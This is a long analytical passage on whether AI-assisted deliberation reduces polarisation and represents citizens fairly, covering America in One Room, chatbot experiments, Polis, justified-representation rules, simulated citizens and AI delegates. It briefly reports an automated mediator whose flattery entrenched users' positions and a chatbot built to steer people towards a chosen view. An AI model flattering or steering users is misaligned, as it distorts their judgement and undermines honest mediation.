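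*Polarization in multidisciplinary perspective* describes three studies by You and Lee, who found that partisans overestimated how much their own party disliked the other. Correcting this belief lowered affective polarisation and support for partisan violence.

Researchers writing in The Fulcrum, an American political news site, say they brought together more than 500 Republicans and Democrats around Philadelphia in 2019. Participants read a short article suggesting that the parties had a surprising amount in common, then talked across party lines. Hostility fell by almost 20%. The reading and the conversation may both have contributed.

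This evidence supports the reply, but other tests of such corrections have found only weak effects, and none of the corrections came from a Polis map or a consultation summary. An accurate map can also discourage people. In the invented town, anyone who hoped the other camp was privately open to compromise would learn that 80% of that camp was not.

### America in One Room

The strongest evidence that deliberation among people can reduce polarisation comes from America in One Room, a Deliberative Poll held without language models. In September 2019, 523 registered voters completed a long weekend of discussion in Dallas (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021, *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*). A control group of 844, recruited from the same national panel, stayed at home and answered essentially the same questions.

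Participants met in moderated groups of about 13 and put questions to panels of experts with opposing views. Before and after, they rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The researchers classed 26 as extremely polarised. On each of these, at least 15% of one party began at one end of the scale and at least 15% of the other party began at the opposite end, while most other members with an opinion leaned towards their party's end.

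The parties moved closer on 22 of the 26 issues. On 20, the movement was significant compared with the control group, including one trade agreement that both parties ended up supporting.

| Proposal | Democrats, before and after | Republicans, before and after | Gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Keep protection for people brought to the US illegally as children | 8.74 → 9.25 | 4.64 → 6.11 | 4.10 → 3.14 |
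| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.31 → 6.34 | 3.26 → 2.57 | 5.05 → 3.77 |
| Give every newborn a government savings bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.08 → 7.94 | 3.49 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

The parties converged on immigration mainly because Republicans moved, and on expensive economic proposals mainly because Democrats did. The gap over savings bonds narrowed because both parties liked the idea less by Sunday. The gap over the Green New Deal widened slightly, but the change was not statistically significant.

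People who started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Some of that was inevitable, since they could not move further out, but they moved significantly more than comparable people in the control group. The parties came significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that were not extremely polarised. Fishkin and colleagues suggest that people with the most partisan views had rarely heard a serious version of the other side's case.

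Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. Democrats' average rating of Republicans rose from 19.5 to 32.6 out of 100, and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20.2 to 34.6. In the control group, both ratings changed by less than a point. These are large gains, though participants on both sides still felt fairly cold towards each other.

*Why Depolarization is Hard* (2025) pools 77 treatments from 25 published studies and finds an average improvement of 5.4 points on a 101-point scale. The improvement in America in One Room was about two and a half times as large, but the event required flying participants to Texas for a weekend.

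People willing to spend a weekend arguing about politics may differ from the control group, who only filled in a questionnaire. But the two groups held almost identical views beforehand on whether their strongest opponents had good reasons or thought clearly. The comparison also can't show which part of the weekend mattered most, though in earlier Deliberative Polls, people who were given only the information showed little or no change.

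### Ten months later

*Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?* (Fishkin, Bolotnyy et al., 2024) reports a follow-up survey of both groups in July 2020. It combines the 26 polarised questions into a single score from liberal to conservative. Participants had moved a good way back towards their original positions, and compared with the control group, they appeared to show no long-term effect on their policy views.

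However, in October 2020, a year after the event, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points among participants and by 3.8 points in the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely and more confident that their political opinions were worth hearing. The researchers call this a civic awakening.

That is evidence of lasting engagement, which is valuable, but not of lasting depolarisation, because people who move together towards one candidate have not necessarily come any closer to supporters of the other. The explanation is also less certain than the difference itself, because it assumes that no unmeasured factor affected both engagement and voting.

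Fishkin and his co-authors argue that it matters little for a public consultation if changes in participants' views fade, because a consultation is meant to find out what people think once they have considered an issue properly. A government can act on the answer while it is fresh. This is fair, but most of the stalled decisions in earlier sections took years. The surveys included no policy questions between the end of the weekend and the following July, so they can't show how long a government would have before participants' views drifted back.

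### Experiments with chatbots

Most AI experiments from 2025 and 2026 that were designed to measure polarisation had people talk to a chatbot, rather than to one another with a chatbot's help. They test whether AI can stand in for a political opponent, not whether it can mediate between opponents.

The most informative study is *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026). In September 2025, 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue and discussed it with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for up to four exchanges. The researchers randomly assigned the chatbot to speak as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and to agree or disagree with the participant. They compared the results with conversations in which the chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party and agreed.

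Agreement from an opponent had the largest effect. Affective polarisation was 5.3 points lower than in the comparison group, a difference equal to about 11% of its starting level, mainly because people felt warmer towards the other party. They also saw the two parties as 9.6 points closer on the issue. This fits the argument that discovering shared ground corrects false beliefs, although the shared ground here was scripted.

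A chatbot ally that disagreed with participants lowered affective polarisation by 3.1 points, but mostly by making people cooler towards their own party. The combined score alone would not show this. A chatbot opponent that disagreed also seemed to reduce polarisation, but the effect disappeared when the researchers looked only at participants who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

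Participants' own views on the issue did not change in any of these conversations. When 1,627 of them answered a follow-up survey at least four weeks later, only one of the differences between the groups remained. People who had talked with a disagreeing ally still saw more distance between themselves and their own party. Because everyone talked to a chatbot, the comparison can't show how participants would have fared without a conversation.

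*Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues, 2026) compared arguing with an AI to writing an essay alone. The 527 American participants argued either for or against their own opinion, then did the same on a new topic two weeks later. Those who defended their own view while the AI argued the opposing side showed the larger immediate fall in both affective and issue polarisation, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Classroom research had suggested that playing devil's advocate would work better.

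Across all conditions, however, AI did not reduce affective polarisation significantly more than writing alone. Only 58 people wrote essays, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Compared with essay writers, people who defended their own view against the AI became less supportive of democratic norms, which suggests that liking opponents more does not guarantee stronger support for those norms.

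The chatbot's manner also seems to matter. *Reducing political polarization through conversations with artificial intelligence* (Hruschka and Appel, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,035 people in which chatbots opposed participants on their most polarised policy views. Counterarguments reduced issue polarisation, while a receptive listening style reduced dislike. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) also reports that talking to a chatbot reduces hostility between parties.

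Experiments on AI that helps people talk to each other are scarcer. The rewording tool tested on people who disagreed about gun laws raised respect slightly but had no lasting effect, and the Habermas Machine brought people closer on prisons and asylum but not on Brexit. Sway, which pairs students who disagree and adds an AI facilitator, may be a much larger source of data. Heterodox Academy (2026), an American group that promotes open debate in universities, reports more than 11,000 users and over 10,000 matched opinions from before and after discussions. Before-and-after data can't by itself separate the effect of the facilitator from that of talking to another student, so the most useful addition would be data on pairs who talk without the facilitator.

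### Fading, and people who were not in the room

Short-lived effects are common in this field, with or without AI. The effects of the treatments pooled in *Why Depolarization is Hard* wore off within two weeks on average. The paper also reports two large experiments in which combining treatments or repeating them brought no substantial improvement. *A post-Brexit intergroup contact intervention reduces affective polarization between Leavers and Remainers* reports a short-term benefit from contact between the two camps, but no effect a month later.

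One exception is an experiment described by CIVICA, an alliance of European universities, in which a conversation with someone from the other political side reduced affective polarisation for at least three months. Participants had expected such conversations to be uncomfortable but enjoyed them as much as talking to people on their own side. It isn't clear why this effect lasted when so many others did not.

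Even a lasting change in 500 people would have little effect on a country. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* argues that taking part in deliberation probably matters more than hearing about it, and that on highly polarised issues, only hearing about it may do little or even backfire. If so, publishing a citizens' assembly's report will not affect readers the way taking part affected the members. The political scientist Yanina Welp goes further in *Why citizens’ assemblies can’t tackle populism* (2026), arguing that such assemblies cannot restore trust.

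AI could let far more people take part in deliberation, which is the hope behind Stanford's automated moderator. But polarisation among voters is only one cause of deadlock. Fishkin and colleagues note that American legislators who stray from the party line face pressure from party whips and the threat of a primary challenge. *Why Depolarization is Hard* concludes that lasting progress will probably require changes in how political elites behave and in the incentives that reward conflict.

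### Conformity and persuasion by the drafter

When people do move closer, they may have weighed better arguments, given in to the group, or followed whoever wrote the text they were shown. It is not possible to tell which of these happened from the smaller gap between their positions alone.

Deliberative Polls have several safeguards against conformity. Participants record their final views in confidential questionnaires and never vote by show of hands. Briefing papers set out arguments for and against each proposal, and moderators are trained to hide their own opinions. In Dallas, more than 90% of participants strongly disagreed that their moderator had sometimes tried to influence the group. They could only report influence they noticed, but a simple political slant in the event would not easily explain the results, because participants moved left on four of the five subjects and right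 on the economy.

An AI mediator that collects views in private avoids much of the group pressure of a meeting, but gives one drafter far more influence, because everyone reads its text. A chatbot can also be designed to steer people towards a particular position. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) describes an experiment by Walter in which GPT-4o spent six minutes encouraging people towards a centrist position. The control chatbot reinforced what people already thought, so some of the difference between the groups may have come from it hardening their opinions. The effect was limited to certain participants, and dislike of opponents changed only modestly. Even a complete success would have shown only that a chatbot could move people towards a position the researcher had chosen.

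Too much deference to participants can cause a different problem by entrenching their positions. In the first study in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026), people prepared for a negotiation by talking to either an AI or a human mediator. The AI made affirming remarks in 36.6% of its messages and the humans in 18.9% of theirs, and users often found the AI too positive. After talking to the AI, people rated the issues as slightly more important on average, while those who talked to a human rated them as less important. The researchers read this as a sign that flattery had entrenched people's positions, and rewrote the AI's instructions so that it would challenge users more.

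Deliberation would be pointless if arguments never changed anyone's mind, so persuasion is not a defect in itself. But participants might have moved just as readily towards the opposite conclusion if the draft had leaned that way. Researchers could test this by giving similar groups drafts from mediators with different leanings. If the groups reached different conclusions, the drafter would have shaped the agreement more than the participants did.

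### The case for a clearer disagreement

Some theorists doubt that convergence should be the goal. Revel and Pénigaud want AI summaries to show irreconcilable tensions as well as common ground, along with the reasons and emotions behind each position. A summary that reported only agreement would mislead citizens about their own collective views.

Mayoral-Macau, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *KITA AI*, have built a similar system. Language-model agents representing different groups argue about a policy, and each objection must quote the claim it attacks. Unanswered objections stand. When the agents fail to agree, the system reports the disagreement as a result in its own right and sets out the reasons and likely consequences for each side. However, the stakeholders are all simulated, and the developers warn that the output is no substitute for consulting the public. They have not yet shown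 that officials make better decisions with the system.

Understanding a disagreement may also make people dislike their opponents less, even if they still disagree. In *Partisan animosity through the lens of blame*, Alam and Gill (2024) gave people a story about how one political opponent came to their beliefs and a message that everyone's experiences shape their politics. Both Democrats and Republicans felt less cold towards the other party afterwards, though nobody had offered them a compromise.

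Governments have to make decisions, and a careful account of why people disagree can leave a bill stalled. How serious this problem is depends on who can block the decision. Where a majority can settle the matter, agreement is helpful but unnecessary. Ireland changed its abortion law although opponents never accepted the terms, and voters there needed an honest account of the choice more than a statement everyone could sign. Where several parties each hold a veto, someone eventually has to find terms that all of them will accept, but a precise list of what they still dispute is a better place to start than 20 points on which they never differed.

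## Who takes part and whose views the result represents

A list of what people agree on or dispute doesn't include every view. Some views are never submitted because the people who hold them don't take part. Others are submitted too late for many people to vote on, or are dropped when someone reduces thousands of statements to a list of five.

### Open invitations and lotteries

An open invitation is cheap and can attract thousands of people, as it did in Bowling Green, but the participants select themselves. vTaiwan's events, for instance, draw mostly well-educated people aged 20 to 40. Tessler and colleagues note that groups with more time, better coordination or more knowledge of the process can be over-represented. The 2,110 volunteers whose answers trained DeepMind's Habermas Machine resembled the UK population reasonably well, but too few of them were over 65.

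A large turnout doesn't make a consultation representative. Suppose a town of 100,000 adults is evenly split over building houses on a park, and 8% of opponents answer the council's consultation but only 4% of supporters do. The council hears from 6,000 people, two-thirds of them against the houses. If turnout doubled on both sides, the result would still be two-thirds against. A random sample of just 400 people, if they all answered, would usually come within five points of the true figure.

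Weighting can sometimes correct the result by giving more weight to answers from groups that are under-represented among the respondents. Suppose half the town is under 50, and 60% of them support the houses, compared with 40% of older people, so support across the whole town is 50%.

| Who is more likely to respond | Support among respondents | Support after weighting by age | True support |
|---|---|---|---|
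| Older people, whatever their view (12% against 4%) | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Opponents, whatever their age (8% against 4%) | 33% | 34% | 50% |

Weighting works in the first case because age explains who responded. It doesn't work in the second because people responded based on their opinion of the houses, and the council doesn't know the opinions of those who didn't respond. Weighting also can't add ideas that nobody raised. If no tenants take part and nobody else mentions rents, there are no votes on rents to weight. Austria's climate assembly could not have weighted its Polis votes because the organisers collected no demographic data.

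Sortition makes it much harder for one side to flood a process, since people need an invitation to join, but those invited can still decline. Snohomish and Deschutes counties each sent about 400 letters for every seat. That ratio doesn't show how many people responded, because organisers choose the panel from everyone who volunteers. Even so, a panel can match the population on age and region and still consist entirely of people who are unusually willing to give up their weekends to take part.

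One safeguard is to ask people's opinions before choosing the panel. South Korea did this in 2017 for a Deliberative Poll on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6 (Jang, Min and colleagues, *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, 2026). The organisers drew the panel from a larger survey that had asked which side people favoured, so they could check whether the panel's starting views roughly matched the public's.

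Small panels are also more prone to sampling error than large consultations. Even a randomly selected group of 40 has a margin of error of about 15 points, so a 60–40 vote is weak evidence of what most residents would think. A minority that makes up 2% of the population will often have no seat.

### Who writes and who votes

People who join participate very unevenly. In the Polis conversations that Gelauff studied, fewer than one participant in six wrote a statement, and participants had access to fewer than half of the statements.

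*Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants in Taiwan's Uber consultation voted on an average of about 11 of the 197 statements. The voting records that Moats and Tseng obtained imply an average of about 27. By either count, the average participant voted on no more than 14% of the statements.

Statements submitted early have an advantage because more participants are still to arrive and vote on them. In the Aufstehen conversation, the largest in Gelauff's sample, 26% of the votes came in the first 24 hours. Most of the people who cast those votes never saw statements submitted on the second day, since few participants return. Polis gives new statements extra priority, but this only helps them reach people who have yet to vote. A late statement's score therefore comes from a different group of people, who may be less committed than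 those who joined early.

Votes can be even more concentrated than authorship. On Community Notes, where users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts, 20% of users give about 80% of the ratings, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026). The most active raters also focus more on particular authors. Polis limits this somewhat by giving each participant one vote per statement, but someone who votes on 200 statements still influences 20 times as many results as someone who votes on ten.

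### Choosing a representative list

Suppose 100 people discuss a transport plan and the council wants a list of five statements. The obvious method is to take the five with the most support.

| Group | People | Statements they agree with | Places among the five most popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus users | 55 | Five about buses | 5 |
| Drivers | 30 | Two about parking | 0 |
| Cyclists | 15 | One about cycle lanes | 0 |

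Each bus statement has 55 supporters, so all five make the list, and 45 people find nothing on it that they agree with.

A rule called justified representation prevents this. If n people are choosing k statements, any group of at least n/k people who all agree with the same statement must include someone who agrees with one of the chosen statements. Here n/k is 20, so the rule covers the 30 drivers but not the 15 cyclists. Replacing one bus statement with a parking statement would satisfy the rule.

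Justified representation is a weak requirement, because it can be met even if only one member of a group of 30 is satisfied. It also guarantees a group of 55 no more than a group of 20. A stricter version, extended justified representation, requires that if 40 people all agree with the same two statements, at least one of them agrees with two or more statements on the list.

Both rules protect what each large group wants, even if the others hate it, whereas Polis's group-informed consensus favours statements that every group can accept. In a deadlock, a representative list is more useful as a record of each side's demands than as a draft agreement.

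The rule is much harder to check when most people haven't voted on most statements. Halpern and colleagues give an example in which the list has room for two statements. Half the public agrees only with statement 1, and the other half agrees with both 2 and 3. All three have 50% support, but a list of 2 and 3 would leave half the public without a statement they agree with.

The totals alone don't show this. The software has to ask the same people about two of these statements to find that 2 and 3 share supporters. Because the statements that matter can't be identified in advance, it has to test a substantial share of all possible pairs. With 200 statements, there are 19,900 pairs. Longer lists can require larger combinations. Halpern and colleagues prove that if the software decides in advance what everyone will see, the number of participants needed can grow at least as fast as the eleventh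 power of the number of statements. At that rate, doubling the number of statements would multiply the number of participants needed by about 2,000.

They let early votes determine what later participants see. The software keeps a provisional list and shows each newcomer the list along with some other statements. It then looks for swaps that would raise a score in which a person's first approved statement counts as 1, their second as 1/2, their third as 1/3, and so on. In the transport example, dropping the fifth bus statement lowers the score by 55 × 1/5 = 11 points and adding a parking statement raises it by 30, so the software makes the swap even though the parking statement is less popular.

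With this method, the number of participants needed grows only slightly faster than the number of statements. Each person must vote on more statements than the final list will contain. But the guarantee covers even the worst possible pattern of opinion, so the number needed can still be very large. For a list of five from 200 statements, with 20 votes per person and 95% confidence, the formula for the basic method gives a requirement of up to 4.3 billion participants.

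Real opinions are easier to represent. Halpern and colleagues simulated a refined version on 13 Polis datasets, with at most 1,000 participants casting 20 votes each. They filled in missing votes with predictions and removed statements with more than 60% approval because these made the task too easy. In 83% of cases, the resulting list passed a test sufficient to establish extended justified representation. Choosing the most popular statements failed that test in 38% of cases, even with every vote available.

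The method's guarantee doesn't cover statements that arrive too late for enough people to vote on them, so Halpern and colleagues suggest a submission deadline. A deadline would treat the statements already submitted more fairly, but people who joined after it could only vote on other people's ideas.

### Building the list from free text

All of these methods choose among statements that someone has already written. Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, use a language model to write new ones from people's answers to open questions. With 100 people and five statements, each statement should represent 20 people. The process works as follows:

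1. The model looks for a statement that some 20 people would all rate highly, making the lowest rating among those 20 as high as possible.
2. The software assigns those 20 people to the statement and sets them aside.
3. It repeats both steps with the remaining 80 people, then 60, 40 and 20.

Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies a stronger rule, balanced justified representation. If any 20 people all rate their assigned statements below 5 out of 6, there is no other statement, even an unwritten one, that all 20 would rate at least 5. The same holds for any other rating level.

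If such a group existed, all 20 members would still have been available when the first of them received a statement, so the model could have written the statement the group preferred. The model chose a statement at least as good for the people assigned to it, so that first member's rating must be at least 5, which contradicts the assumption.

This depends on a model that always finds the best statement and predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. In tests, the predictions of OpenAI's GPT-4o were off by an average of 0.93 points on a scale from 0 to 6. When two ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The information it was given included each person's written views and their ratings of four other statements on the same subject.

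The researchers then used the method to produce five statements on abortion from the views of 100 Americans, and tested them on another 100. Of these, 84 thought that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one rated it below "well". This is an impressive result on such a divisive subject, although Revel and Pénigaud note that participants liked statements from a simple prompt about as much. The 84 also may not have agreed with one another, since the five statements could conflict.

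Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia (2025), in *Generative Social Choice*, calculated how much the guarantee weakens when the model makes mistakes. If its predictions can be wrong by one point in either direction, and the statements it writes can fall one point short of the intended rating, a group could receive statements up to three points worse than one it would have preferred, because prediction errors count twice. No algorithm can guarantee better with a model that makes these errors. If the model finds statements with only 80% of the support available, a group must be 25% larger to qualify for the guarantee.

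Boehmer and colleagues also divide the words on the list among participants, so that a view held by nine people in ten gets about nine times as much space as the opposite view. They tested the system using data from 41 people in an earlier Polis conversation in Bowling Green, but had a language model score the results instead of asking those people. The system's list scored 3.54 out of 6 on average, compared with 3.06 for a list from a single prompt.

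### When the model misreads some people more than others

The Habermas Machine also depends on predictions of participants' preferences. Tessler and colleagues compare a model that misreads some participants to an election that gives some voters a confusing ballot. They cite research suggesting models may be less accurate for people who write in non-standard English.

*Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models, which predict which of several texts people will prefer. On average, the models were four percentage points less accurate on texts in African American Language than on texts in White Mainstream English. The gap is modest, and none of the tests involved political mediation. But these errors affect the same people repeatedly, so adding participants won't cancel them out.

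The Habermas Machine lets group members rank the four finalist statements themselves, which limits the effect of the model's wrong predictions, but they can't bring back a statement the model wrongly eliminated earlier. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people their predicted rankings so they can correct them, and asking them more questions when the model is uncertain.

### Simulated citizens

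Some researchers use language models to predict what people would think of proposals they have never seen. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election, when volunteers chose between pairs of policies from a list of 67 taken from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro. Models trained on some of these choices predicted the others more accurately than a rule that assumed people always backed their own side's policies. Adding the models' predictions to a sample also improved estimates of what the whole group wanted. The models were already old by 2026, so newer ones might do better.

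A newer model doesn't help much if it has little information about the person it is simulating. Jang and colleagues gave six recent models, including two from OpenAI's GPT-6 family, profiles of 640 imaginary Koreans and asked the models about environmental and family policy. The answers differed from national surveys by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. In tests with one of the GPT-6 models, detailed life stories made the answers no more accurate than basic demographics did.

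The simulated citizens were also too alike. When that model answered the original survey questions, two simulated citizens of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same pair of answers 46% to 47% of the time, compared with 4% to 8% for real people. A convener who used such simulations would miss many of the disagreements within each group.

Jang and colleagues then tried to recreate the Shin-Kori poll using the records of 498 survey respondents. They gave six models each person's age, sex, province, occupation and party. Before any discussion, 29% to 89% of the simulated citizens who took a side wanted to finish the reactors, depending on the model, compared with 57% of the real panel. After the simulated debate, most favoured stopping construction in all six models, whereas the real panel ended with 59% in favour of finishing.

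GPT-4o probably did better in Fish and colleagues' test because participants had already explained their views on abortion at length, which is much better evidence of what they think than five facts about them.

In KITA AI, language-model agents argue on behalf of different groups. Unless the user chooses these groups, a language model decides who has a stake in the policy. Mayoral-Macau and colleagues acknowledge that later stages can't recover the views of a group missing from this list. They report no measure of how accurately the agents represent real groups. Such a system may still help officials notice arguments they had overlooked, which Jang and colleagues consider the most promising use of simulated deliberation.

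### AI delegates and consent

*Habermolt* gives each user an AI delegate that interviews them, keeps a written record of their views and can join discussions without asking them first. By May 2026, the platform's 159 delegates had contributed 2,404 opinions to 140 discussions.

Delegates wrote more similar opinions when they had not first interviewed their users on the topic. These opinions averaged 0.745 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.649 for opinions written after an interview. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Longer records of users' views did not make the opinions more distinctive. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, and it measures variety, not whether delegates represented their users correctly.

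Users can correct their delegates, but only eight of the 91 who had submitted an opinion through a delegate hosted by *Habermolt* had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and some may never have checked what their delegates wrote. A correction changes what the delegate writes in future but not what it has already contributed to similar discussions.

Even a perfectly accurate delegate would face the objection that predicting someone's consent is different from obtaining it. People who consent can set conditions first and can be held to their word afterwards. This matters a great deal in a deadlock, because if a model predicts that a taxi association will accept new fare rules, the association is still free to fight them.

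Supporters of AI delegates could reply that elected politicians also act without consulting constituents on each vote, and that *Habermolt*'s users chose to have a delegate. But voters can find out how their representative voted and remove them, whereas a *Habermolt* user may not know that their delegate has taken part. Simulated citizens are harder to defend this way, because the people they are supposed to represent haven't chosen to delegate. *Habermolt*'s developers warn that inaccurate delegates could distort a result while making participation look broad, and that the people affected might never notice.

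Predictions raise fewer problems when real people still make the final choice. For example, a model can reduce thousands of possible statements to a handful, which participants then vote on. DemocracyNext also describes software that makes no predictions and prompts people to set out their own values and notice tensions in their reasoning before they deliberate.

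## Who controls the process, who is bound by it and whether the public accepts it

Even a perfectly representative group can only answer the question the convener asks. Whether other people should accept the answer depends on fair input, a process they can inspect, and an outcome with some authority behind it. A deliberation may meet only some of these conditions. For instance, an opinion map may be accurate and open to inspection even though no official has a duty to read it.

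### What the convener decides before anyone votes

Participants in Polis do not fully control the agenda, even though they write most of the statements. Gelauff lists many choices that belong to the convener alone. The convener introduces the topic, seeds and moderates statements, sets the rules for joining and chooses whether to make the data public. Conveners also decide who hears about the conversation and when to send reminders, and Gelauff suggests these decisions may matter more than the settings.

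The choice of seed statements can change the findings even when residents' opinions are the same. In the invented town that is evenly split over building houses on a park, the council's housing department might seed the statement "Any new homes should spare the oldest trees", which 80% of the project's supporters and 90% of its opponents accept. A parks charity might instead seed "The council should fill empty buildings before it builds on grass", which 75% of supporters and 95% of opponents accept. The department could then accurately report that residents agree on terms for the new homes, and the charity could accurately report that they agree on looking elsewhere first. But opponents who accept the department's statement are only saying what they would want if the homes were built, and they still oppose building them.

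Participants can add their own statements, but they have to think of them, get them past the moderator and attract enough votes. Participants in the Los Angeles fire consultation had even less say, because experts and a language model drafted all 19 options on the ballot.

The questions in DeepMind's experiments with the Habermas Machine had a similar origin. Palomo Hernández points out that a language model generated them from examples written by the researchers, who then removed any that seemed likely to provoke extremist or offensive answers. One example asked whether horoscopes are good for people to read. Another asked whether it would be a good idea to "further increase" corporate taxes, which may suggest that taxes have already gone up a lot. Palomo Hernández concedes that writing the questions isn't strictly part of the machine, which could also work on questions that participants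 chose.

The convener has another chance to shape the result when writing the summary. Gelauff reports that organisers, journalists and researchers usually lead with the number of opinion groups, although that number depends partly on the software. Conveners can also publish nothing. Anyone can run Polis on their own server, and there is no public register of conversations. Gelauff found mentions of 293 conversations by searching the web, but a web search will miss any that a disappointed convener kept quiet.

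These powers are especially awkward in a deadlock, where the convener is often one of the parties. A ministry that has already ruled against a company, for example, is poorly placed to write the opening question about that company by itself. As a precaution, the opposing sides could agree on the question and the seed statements before voting opens, and each could add a short comment to the final report. Reaching agreement would take time, and a party that benefits from the deadlock could use the negotiations to prolong it.

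### Whether outsiders can check the result

Open-source code does not make a platform fully transparent. Moats and Tseng note that even when a platform publishes its formulas, its algorithms interact with incoming data in ways that make it hard to work out afterwards what they did and why. Gelauff ran into this problem when trying to reproduce the opinion groups that Polis reported.

Language models are harder to inspect because they don't follow fixed rules. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that this opacity could undermine the legitimacy of model-drafted statements. They see the Habermas Machine's voting rule as a partial remedy, since people can examine and debate how the system combines preferences. But the machine applies that rule to predicted rankings when it picks four of 64 candidate statements for the first vote, so participants never see the other 60.

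People can reasonably decide whether to accept a text without knowing how it was drafted, as legislators do when they vote on bills, if they read it critically. They may not do so if they think the machine that wrote it is impartial. In Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation*, the technology ethicist Henrik Skaug Sætra warns that the neutral appearance of AI-written statements could discourage people from questioning them. Participants in DeepMind's experiments rated the machine's statements as less biased than those of human mediators. This could be because the statements were fairer, because people gave a machine the benefit of the doubt, or both.

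### Four levels of duty

A government can accept anything from no obligation at all to a public vote on the result.

| Duty | What the government must do | How the terms can still fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | Officials ignore them |
| Reasoned reply | Accept or reject each proposal and explain why | Officials give their reasons and refuse |
| Mandatory vote | Put the proposals to the legislature by a deadline | A majority votes against them |
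| Referendum | Put the proposals to the public | Voters reject them, or too few support them |

Where officials have no duty to reply, as at vTaiwan, a party that wants to block a decision only has to wait. A duty to reply, as on Taiwan's Join platform, doesn't give officials a reason to change their minds, but it puts a refusal on record, and the stated reasons may reveal whether they object to the substance or are protecting someone.

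A mandatory vote would prevent opponents from keeping a proposal off the agenda, which is one of the easiest ways to block it. A committee chair or coalition partner would have to oppose it openly. President Macron came close to accepting such a requirement when he promised to pass on the French climate convention's proposals "unfiltered", but ministries weakened many of them. A recommendation is rarely a finished bill, and whoever turns it into legal language can change what it does. A mandatory vote would therefore need a rule about who writes the text, and perhaps a right for participants to say whether it matches what they proposed.

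A referendum can bypass legislators, but it hands the decision to people who mostly haven't deliberated. British Columbia's government promised in advance a referendum on any new voting system that a citizens' assembly proposed. In 2005, 57.7% of voters supported the assembly's choice, but the government had set a threshold of 60%, so the old system stayed. In Ireland, by contrast, politicians were free to ignore the assembly's advice to hold a referendum on abortion.

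Stronger duties to act on a consultation's result also give people more reason to seek control of the earlier stages. Few people will fight over the seed statements when nobody has to act on the result. If the result went automatically to a referendum, every party would have a reason to influence the question, the invitations and the moderation, and organised groups would have more reason to distort the vote.

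### Openwashing and the case for elected bodies

Chia-liang Kao, the g0v co-founder, told MIT Technology Review that if governments ignore vTaiwan's recommendations, people may come to see the process as "openwashing", a pretence of openness. Kao said the goal has to be legislation. In the same article, Beth Noveck of New York University's Governance Lab said that most of the dozens of similar projects her group lists don't bind governments either, which makes it hard for them to win credibility with citizens.

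Good deliberation may not overcome that suspicion. *The trust building use of minipublics in times of democratic crisis* examines the citizens' panels that the European Union held in 2021 and 2022 for its Conference on the Future of Europe. Participants valued the discussions but doubted that the institutions had been sincere in asking for their views or would respond to them. The article attributes this mistrust to participants' view of the EU itself rather than to any fault in the panels. If that is right, better software would have done little to reduce the mistrust.

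Critics of binding powers reply that elected bodies should keep the final decision. The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that if a citizens' forum had strong authority, everyone outside it would have to show "blind deference" to its judgement. According to *Catching the Deliberative Wave*, she thinks this would violate democratic self-government and prevent people from accepting the forum's decisions. Voters can also remove a legislator, but not a participant chosen by lot or a volunteer on a website. The objection seems stronger when a language model has drafted the result, because outsiders would also be deferring to a system that few of them could examine. Tessler and colleagues accept the general point, and say that the Habermas Machine isn't intended to produce binding policy on its own.

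This is a good argument against automatic adoption, but it doesn't answer the charge of openwashing. A legislature can keep the power to decide and still owe people a deadline, a reply and a recorded vote. A consultation is a sham when people are invited to shape a decision that officials have already made or don't intend to make. Kao's standard is too demanding, since a government can consider a proposal honestly and still turn it down. A better test is whether the convener said in advance what it would do with the result, and whether it has ever adopted something it previously opposed.

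Even a binding commitment can be empty if the question is narrow enough. For example, a council that had already decided to build on a park could promise to let residents choose the colour of the park's benches. Curato, in *New report examines risks to the governance of deliberative assemblies*, names restrictive remits and ambiguous impact among the main threats to such bodies. For its commitment to mean much, a convener therefore has to give up some control over both the question and the answer.

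### A German experiment on willingness to take part

People also have to be willing to join. In *Artificial Intelligence in deliberation*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025) ran an experiment to test whether the mere mention of AI puts them off. They preregistered their hypotheses and planned analysis, then surveyed 1,850 German adults in February 2025, using quotas to match the population on age, gender, region and education.

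Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks in an online deliberation, drawn at random from a list of 12 that included choosing participants, summarising contributions, checking facts and translating. The descriptions attributed three of the tasks, chosen at random, to AI and the other three to humans. After each description, respondents said how interested they would be in taking part. They also rated the quality they expected by answering questions on whether the process would be fair, trustworthy and open to diverse views.

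| Result | Human facilitation | AI facilitation | Average difference in scale points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing to take part | 47.4% | 40.0% | −0.30 (−0.34 to −0.26) |
| Expected quality above the midpoint | 56.9% | 47.5% | −0.29 (−0.32 to −0.26) |

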